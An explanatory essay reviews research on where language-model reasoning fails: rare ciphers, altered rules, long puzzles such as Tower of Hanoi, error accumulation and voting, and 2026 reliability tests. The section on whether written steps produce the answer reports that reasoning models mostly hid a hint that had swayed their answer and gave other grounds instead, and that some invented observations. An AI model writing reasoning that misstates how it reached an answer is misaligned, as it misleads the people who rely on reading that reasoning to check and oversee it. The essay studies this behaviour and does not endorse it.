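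At first, o1 showed almost no gap between common and rare tasks. Earlier models had been much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters. o1 scored 100 per cent on the first task and 99.9 per cent on the second, though it used far more tokens on the second. Scores this close to 100 per cent can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also did better on ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only when the answer was not a likely sentence.

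A newer test suggests that the remaining gap between shifts can become very small. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on 625 coded words spread evenly over all 25 shifts. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B got 44.2 per cent right and GPT-4o got 79.5 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, got 93.6 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 98.4 per cent at its highest. At the highest setting it made only ten errors, which leaves little room for a difference between common and rare shifts.

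But all 625 words came from the most likely of Prabhakar and colleagues' five groups, so the test didn't measure performance on unlikely answers, where o1 made most of its errors. The scores also depended heavily on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues told o3-mini to choose a strategy before solving the problem, its score at the highest setting dropped to 24.6 per cent. They attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format, not to bad decoding.

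The effect of frequency is easier to see when a model has to do more than decode. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2026) tested whether models could reason through a problem while writing in a cipher. Even the leading models in the study struggled with lesser-known ciphers, although they could reason accurately in rot-13. Models tended to reason better in ciphers that were more common in training text. Together with the results for o1, this suggests that training for reasoning lowers the error rate on easy problems until the effect of frequency is hard to measure, while the effect persists on harder ones. A high score on common material therefore does not guarantee a similar score on rare material.

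### Familiar tasks under a different rule

Another way to test for reliance on common text is to change one rule of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with eleven tasks. These included adding in base 9, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and working with a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

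In base 9, the digits go up to 8, and 10 stands for nine. To add 34 and 28, we start with 4 + 8, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over. We write 3 and carry 1. Then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. The steps are the same in base 10, except that we carry at ten and get 62.

According to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*, GPT-4 got more than 95 per cent of two-digit additions right in base 10 but fewer than 20 per cent in base 9. To check that models understood the changed rule, Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. On most of the eleven tasks, the models still did better than chance under the changed rules. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on methods that work only under the usual conditions.

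Those methods could be algorithms rather than recitation. GPT-J, for example, adds using angles, but its circle of period 10 gives the last digit only in base 10. A model that added this way would need an extra conversion step for base 9, much as Llama converts 14 into February when it counts months. Outside researchers can't check whether GPT-4 used such a method, because OpenAI has not released its parameters. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4's skill at addition was narrow, but weak evidence that it had merely memorised sums. It also tested models from 2023, several generations behind those of 2026.

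### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and wrote 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the steps needed to solve it. In a separate test, they added a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

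The table gives the scores of six of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took both kinds of drop as a sign that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data instead of reasoning logically. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. The researchers also suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, which would have inflated the scores in the first column.

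The evidence from changing the names and numbers in problems is weaker than it looks. A model whose true accuracy is 87 per cent can easily score anywhere from 80 to 94 on 100 questions by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact. Critics prefer a test that allows for chance in both the original and new scores, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be significant under those critics' assumptions.

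*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the models with a method that accounts for how hard each question is. Only eight showed a significant change. The new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. When the paper allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

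Długosz and colleagues then varied the format of the worked examples in the prompt, and found different causes in different models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote Python code and left the calculation to a computer, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Gemma-2b did better with a format that listed the given quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of them. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was reliance on patterns from training.

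The objections do not apply to the test with irrelevant clauses, which the re-analysis left out. Chance cannot explain a fall in accuracy from about 95 to 63 per cent over thousands of questions. The errors were also systematic, because models turned the extra clause into an arithmetic operation. They seem to follow a heuristic of using every number, which usually works because school problems rarely include one that the solution doesn't need. Even eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause did not generally prevent the errors.

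Some of the extra clauses are arguably ambiguous, though. In one question, the solver must find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a person might reasonably assume that it is relevant.

Neither study included a model released after 2024, and Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so we can't use the drops to estimate how the strongest models of 2026 would do. Even among the 2024 models, new names and numbers had almost no effect on GPT-4o, and o1-preview lost far less accuracy than the small models when a question contained an irrelevant clause.

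### Rules that ordinary text never follows

Zimmerman and colleagues used invented languages to test a model on output that is unlikely in ordinary text. In one experiment, they tried to distinguish following a rule from repeating what is in the prompt. They asked for an ordinary English story, then for another ordinary story after showing the model a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, and finally for a story in a new language built from those pairs.

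Rare pairs typically made up 0 per cent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's ordinary stories. Their share was 0.2 per cent when the prompt only listed the pairs and 57 per cent when it asked the model to use them. The share rose similarly for OLMo and Qwen, to 71 and 63 per cent. Llama, which had no training as an assistant, barely used the pairs even when asked.

The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. The models also cannot have copied their exact matches on the hardest translation task from the prompt, because the answer shared no characters with it.

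The results show that models can follow such rules, but not that they do so reliably. The researchers' automatic checks covered only parts of each rule. Surface cues still had some effect. Just listing the rare pairs made every model use them slightly more in stories that were supposed to be ordinary English, and for Qwen their share rose from 0 to 2.1 per cent.

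## Long puzzles and written-out reasoning

GPT-4 could hardly decode a shift cipher until it wrote out the letters one at a time. Writing out steps helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a long calculation may need more steps in a row than one pass through those layers allows. But every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Researchers study both effects with puzzles they can lengthen without changing the rules.

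### What fits into one pass

Suppose a coin is under one of five cups, and someone swaps two cups at a time, 1,000 times. The obvious method is to update the coin's position after each swap. Within one pass, this would take a layer for each swap. A model with only 80 layers can still use this method if it writes down the coin's position after each swap, because every token it writes adds another pass.

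But some long calculations have shortcuts. A network can add 64 numbers in six rounds instead of 63 by adding them in pairs, then adding the 32 results in pairs, and so on. Theorists therefore ask which problems a fixed-depth network can solve however long the input is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Fixed-depth circuits whose size grows only polynomially with the input can solve these problems. Adding a list of numbers is in the class, but most theorists believe that following an arbitrary series of swaps is not.

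The table shows how the picture changes when a transformer may write steps before it answers an input of length n.

| Number of written steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
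| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the result about P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes. Their proof assumes that the numbers inside the network become slightly more precise as the input grows, and that attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions. The conclusion that written steps add power also depends on TC⁰ being smaller than P, which nobody has proved. The theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them.

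Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the difference in practice. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of those words. The score was the longest list a model could handle with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written steps, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words. With written reasoning, the longest list was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. Since addition has a shortcut, the low scores reflect what the models had learned to do in one pass, not a theoretical limit.

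### Small errors over many moves

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, discs are stacked on one of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the solver moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then the largest, then the smaller ones onto it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs.

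If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

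Sinha and colleagues turn the calculation round to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chance of success s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, a model has the same chance of completing a task of 693 steps. The second model would score only slightly higher on a test of short questions, but it could complete tasks ten times as long.

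Nouha Dziri and colleagues argued in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that errors accumulate in this way, and that models also solve long problems by matching fragments of calculations from their training data. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59 per cent of the time. When they trained GPT-3 on multiplication, it did very well on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Its right answers also contained more sub-calculations that had appeared in training than its wrong answers did. Chang and colleagues later defined a similar idea called "coverage", in which a learner can only generalise to inputs that it can assemble from familiar pieces. Those models are now old, but a larger dispute arose in 2025 over whether reasoning models do anything different.

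### Apple's puzzle experiments

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

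The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without written reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the reasoning models also started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

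The number of moves alone did not explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. But it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11, and made its first mistake as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, this is another case where a model's performance depends on how common a text is. They concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

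### Which objections hold

The best-known reply, which came within days, was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), largely written by Claude Opus. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple's team had included such puzzles and counted them as failures by the models. The objection is correct, and the revised Apple paper considers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It also notes that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

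Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The larger boat allows a simple routine in which one pair ferries the others across, one pair at a time, and nobody is separated from their agent. The smaller boat leaves far fewer valid sequences of crossings.

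Lawsen's second objection was that the solutions were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for solutions with up to 12 discs. Lawsen conceded that the models failed well before that, but suggested that they cut their answers short, and cited one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early cannot account for most of the failures, because in the eight-disc puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had Gemini solve the puzzle in stages, so that it never had to write many moves at once, and it still struggled at about eight discs.

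Randomness in the choice of tokens did not explain the failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2 per cent under the usual random choice.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. They were very accurate, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test reasoning, not tool use. Someone who needs the solution can run the program, but writing it does not require a model to keep track of the discs, so success at writing it is little evidence that a model can work through the moves itself.

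The result helps explain why giving the models the algorithm as a hint did not improve their results in Apple's tests. If the models already knew the method, their difficulty was in carrying it out. The hint for Checkers Jumping was also a poor test of whether the models could follow instructions, because it described a trial-and-error search that does not specify which move to make next.

The failures show that these models could not reliably carry out a simple procedure for a few hundred moves, even if they could state it. They do not show that the models cannot reason, since many people also fail with eight discs, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM that otherwise supported the Apple paper.

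### Where the errors fall

Apple's results do not fit a constant error rate. A first mistake around move 40 or 50 suggests that a model gets roughly 2 per cent of its moves wrong. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time (0.98³¹ ≈ 0.53). It did better than that, so its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzle. It also sometimes got past move 100 with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve.

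A model's own earlier mistakes can make it less accurate later in a long task. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total over many turns of a conversation. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. They then replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with answers that included a chosen share of errors. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the earlier answers had no errors.

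A system trained to continue text might well behave this way, because a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them. But Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may also have made the models less likely to continue the pattern.

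If errors are independent, repeated tries can remove them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model not trained for reasoning, solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. The prompt gave the strategy, and a separate call to the model produced each move from the current position. For each move, the system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and kept collecting answers until one led every other by three votes. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

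If p is the chance of a right answer and there is only one rival wrong answer, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the right answer with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

When each sampled move has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right and the winner must lead by three votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. A million moves then have about a 99.9 per cent chance of all being right, compared with practically none without voting. But if accuracy is only 40 per cent at some position, the vote picks the right move 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further.

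*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such positions in Checkers Jumping. The prompts also gave the best strategy, and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time at a few "hard steps". The table gives GPT-5.2's success rates at a low reasoning setting. The last column shows a method where the model predicts eight moves at a time whenever its answers disagree, and the system combines predictions that start from neighbouring positions.

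| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers of each colour and never with 15 or 17. A model that applied one rule everywhere would not alternate like this. The pattern is closer to the mix of right and wrong answers to neighbouring questions that the heuristics account predicts, though nobody has traced the computation inside the model. Different models also had trouble with largely different steps, so the difficulty depends partly on the model. A user could use these differences by having several models vote.

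### Newer models and other tasks

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly, often by more than 50 per cent, beyond a size that differed between puzzles. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy.

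They argue that a model with a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to heuristics. But accumulating errors can also cause a sudden collapse. A model that follows the right algorithm and gets 99.9 per cent of moves right would solve 77 per cent of puzzles with eight discs but only 2 per cent with twelve. The shape of the curve therefore fits both explanations. The hard steps in Checkers Jumping are better evidence because the position of the errors can distinguish between them.

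The strongest recent models still get worse as tasks grow longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which each event must lead to the next. GPT-6 Astra's scores at 13 steps were roughly a fifth of its scores on short sequences. The scores fell much less when the model used Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The benchmark's scores combine several skills, so the decline does not measure the error rate per step.

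Failures on long puzzles are also weak evidence of what a model can achieve elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discusses Apple's results alongside the gold medals that reasoning models won at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. One difference is that a model looking for a proof can abandon a false start and try again, whereas a single illegal move invalidates a Tower of Hanoi solution.

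The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly documented reasoning failures case by case, and it leaves open whether models reason as people do. More cases will not settle that question unless the tests also distinguish between the possible causes of failure. A model may fail because it has not learned the method, makes a mistake while carrying it out, or has never encountered a problem of that form.

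### Unfamiliar tasks, lengths and formats

Researchers can isolate the effect of unfamiliar problems only if they know exactly what a model was trained on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) presents DataAlchemy, an artificial environment in which Zhao and colleagues trained language models from scratch. The tasks were simple operations on strings of letters, such as a shift cipher, and the models learned to write out the intermediate steps. The researchers then changed the combination of operations, the length of the problem or the format of the prompt.

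The models did well on problems like those in training but failed as the problems became less similar. They could write fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution and argue that the steps imitate those in the training data.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to write convincing steps without learning a procedure that generalises, but it doesn't show that large models do the same. A network trained on problems of only one length can fit its training data without learning a rule for all lengths, whereas large models are trained on problems of many lengths and formats. Similarly, Li and Webb's networks handled words in new roles much better after training on larger vocabularies. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train their models with the kind of reinforcement learning that distinguishes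 reasoning models from earlier ones.

GPT-5's 2,176 steps are evidence against a very narrow limit, because Sinha and colleagues generated the dictionaries at random, so the model cannot have memorised the sums. But looking up numbers and adding them is a familiar kind of task. Nobody can yet say how unfamiliar a problem has to be before the written steps stop working for large models, because the models' training data is very large and mostly secret.

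### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A reader who checks a model's reasoning usually assumes that the answer came from the steps on the page. GPT-4's cipher answers already cast doubt on this, because the model often wrote the wrong letters and then gave the right word. To test the assumption, researchers alter a step and see what happens to the answer. *LIFT* (2025) scores a step by how much the change lowers the logarithm of the answer's probability:

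score = log P(answer with original steps) − log P(answer with altered step)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is about 1.1. A score of zero means the altered step made no difference.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which a woman has five apples and buys three more, and the written step "5 + 3 = 8" is changed to "5 + 7 = 12". A model may ignore the change and continue with eight apples, correct the step because the question said three, or continue with twelve. The first two reactions lead to the same answer, so comparing only final answers would not distinguish them, even though only the second shows that the model checked its text against the question.

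A wrong answer after a reasoning step is altered is also ambiguous, because the odd sentence may have confused the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses changes that should lead to one particular new answer. If each apple costs two dollars, a model that relies on the altered step should answer 24 dollars instead of 16. Swapping a partial sum inside a network follows the same logic.

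In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note pointing to one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. In most cases, the reasoning gave other grounds for an answer the model would not have chosen without the hint.

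Written steps are more likely to be necessary on a long calculation than on a question that the model can answer at once. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the model can do in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results. GPT-4's steps on the shift cipher, for instance, helped only when they contained the decoded letters. On the multiple-choice questions, a hint can settle the answer without any long calculation.

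Longer reasoning is not a sign of a better answer either. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined the written reasoning of open models on interactive visual puzzles. In 68 per cent of the attempts analysed, the model's wrong belief appeared within the first two steps, when the typical attempt had produced only 18 per cent of its reasoning. The models invented observations in 58 per cent of the shortest quarter of attempts and 85 per cent of the longest quarter. The study did not vary length experimentally, so harder puzzles may have caused both the longer reasoning and the inventions. Even so, a long justification is not evidence that the model examined the puzzle carefully.

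How much a reader can check depends on the task. In the Tower of Hanoi, the written moves are the solution, so a simple program can verify them however the model found them. If a model recommends one job applicant over another, a reader can check the facts it cites, but its written reasoning may leave out the factor that decided the choice. To test for a hidden factor, the reader can change one detail that should not matter, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the recommendation changes.

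## Elementary questions put to the strongest models of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove since 1859. Four days later, Google DeepMind published a test with questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. None of the 18 models tested answered every question correctly every time.

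According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, AI had helped solve hundreds of other long-standing problems since September. In October, for instance, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis.

### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 544 prompts, 316 with a picture and 228 with text only. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The models answered every prompt six times, without web search or code.

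Suppose one family has four questions, each about the steaming mugs in a different picture, and a model answers each question four times. It miscounts once and gets the other 15 answers right. Its accuracy on a single try, called pass@1, is 15/16, or 94 per cent. It also gets full credit on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once. But it gets no credit on family pass⁴, which requires all 16 answers to be right.

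The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try and 100 per cent on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8 per cent on family pass⁴, the strictest measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on family pass⁴ with 92.4 per cent, compared with 80.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest model solved nearly every family at least once, but solved only 18.6 per cent of families every time.

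Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found a similar gap in agents, which often fail to solve a task consistently even when they are able to solve it. They tend to take similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order.

### How the errors cluster

If each answer independently had a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The measured average of 85.8 per cent is much higher, so the wrong answers must be concentrated in relatively few families.

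The published scores also give a rough idea of how concentrated the errors are. Astra got 97.8 per cent of single tries right, so it gave an average of 16 × 0.022 = 0.35 wrong answers per family. These all fell in the 7.6 per cent of families that it did not get entirely right, so each of those families had an average of 0.35 / 0.076 = 4.6 wrong answers. If the errors had been independent, such a family would typically have contained just one.

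| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Average of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 97.8% | about 97% |
| All 16 right, if errors were independent | 70% | 61% |
| All 16 right, as measured | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Wrong answers per imperfect family, if independent | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong answers per imperfect family, from the scores | 4.6 | about 3.4 |

Astra might average 4.6 wrong answers out of 16 because it almost always fails one of the four variants and gets the other three right, or because it fails each variant about three times in ten. Asking the same question again would be likely to alert the user to a wrong answer only in the second case.

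Clustering also changes what the scores imply for longer tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy can still fail most tasks with many steps if the errors compound. If the errors cluster, a model could complete many steps of a kind it handles well, but a single step of a kind it usually gets wrong, like the "hard steps" in Checkers Jumping, would probably make it fail the task.

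### Mistakes in seeing

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31 per cent of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23 per cent. One public example shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue.

The share is high partly, but not only, because 58 per cent of the prompts contain a picture. Even if all the remaining errors came from text-only prompts, models would have answered wrongly about twice as often on prompts with pictures as on those without.

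Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning before the answer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. Written steps help with long calculations, but they are less useful if the model has misread the picture. For example, a model that mistakes a yellow letter for a green one can correctly list the words, count to the third letter of each and check the order of the colours, and still answer wrongly.

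In another test from autumn 2026, Scale Labs and the startup Elorian gave 25 models 522 questions about pictures and video clips, such as whether a car would fit through the gap between parked cars. People got 93.1 per cent right and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 per cent, according to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report. An analysis of more than 8,500 wrong answers attributed 94 per cent to failures of vision and 5 per cent to logic. Letting the models reason more did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Cropping the pictures to the relevant part made little difference.

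The 94 per cent figure is less clear-cut than it sounds, because some of the questions ask who in a room has unspoken authority or what a person intends to do. Someone can see every face in the room and still answer these wrongly, so mistakes on them are weaker evidence of a problem with vision than miscounted mugs are.

### Which accounts fit

A procedure with one weak step would explain much of this. A model could apply a sound counting method to a faulty representation of the picture and get the wrong total. The algorithm account predicts such errors. It also fits the finding that reasoning helps more with text, where a model doesn't have to extract the letters and numbers from an image.

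If the heuristics account is right, models should answer some questions correctly and neighbouring ones wrongly. The families seem useful for testing this because their variants share the same logic, though variants with pictures can still differ in difficulty. If the mugs overlap in one picture and stand apart in another, almost any method of counting will do worse on the first. The variants with pictures are therefore less tightly controlled than the school mathematics problems in which researchers changed only the names and numbers.

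The test provides little evidence about pattern matching, because it does not compare common and rare questions of equal difficulty. It also does not test directly for a world model. We could test for one directly by asking a model how many mugs there are in a picture, how many are steaming and how many are not. If the model answered 7, 3 and 5, it could not be reading all three numbers from one coherent representation of the scene. If it answered 7, 3 and 4 when there were eight mugs, its representation would be coherent but wrong.

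### What the scores do not estimate

The scores do not measure how often the models make mistakes in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues wrote their seed questions in May and June 2026 and tried them four times each on five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once, and if it was simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to fail. This rule excluded questions that all five models answered correctly every time, which probably include most simple questions that people ask.

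In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate reliability. A fault-finding test should concentrate on inputs likely to cause failures. A test of reliability should use inputs that represent what particular users will ask under particular conditions. It may find fewer new faults, but it gives better evidence of how the system will perform for those users. For example, a warehouse manager who wants to count boxes with a model should test it on a random sample of the warehouse's own photographs. *Humanity's First Exam* is mainly meant to find faults, as is the public competition that accompanies it, which offers prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

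People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt. The best models score higher than that average on a single attempt. The raters' average does not measure how often a person would get all 16 answers in a family right, so it is not evidence that people are more consistent than Astra. The models' mistakes are surprising mainly because the same models can do things that almost no person can.

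### Why the proof can be trusted

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, and Claude far surpassed him in the final stages, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The result was about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. Alpöge does not yet understand all of the arguments.

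Mathematicians can rely on the proof anyway because it is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, and their sum as 2(m + n), which is even. If it writes the sum as 2mn instead, Lean rejects the step, no matter how convincing the surrounding explanation is. Lean also accepts any correct step, even one the model found by luck or by imitating a textbook.

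A checker of this kind turns occasional success into a reliable result. If one attempt in 100 produces a valid proof, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. The checker then picks out a valid proof. The failed attempts use up time and computing power, but their errors do not end up in the theorem. The same model would be useless for a task in which all 500 attempts had to be right.

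This works only if the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. A language model can also act as a checker, but *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that it has two error rates, one for accepting bad answers and one for rejecting good ones. In the paper's example, GPT-4 made plans for rearranging blocks, and 40 of its first 100 plans were valid. If a second model misjudged 10 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones, it would accept 36 good plans and 6 bad ones, so 86 per cent of the accepted plans would be valid. But if only one candidate in 100 were right, as might happen with a hard proof, the same checker would accept about 11 wrong candidates for every right one.

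The proof also has to prove the right statement. Lean would accept a proof of any claim about all numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 5, because no such numbers exist and the claim is trivially true. A careless definition can make an important theorem just as empty. People therefore have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, though not the millions of lines that prove it. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, states that certain points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line.

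The day after Alpöge's announcement, specialists from the communities around Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the formal statement matched the hypothesis, that all the files compiled, and that the proof relied on no additional unproven assumptions. Several independently written programs checked the reasoning, which guards against a bug in any one of them. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

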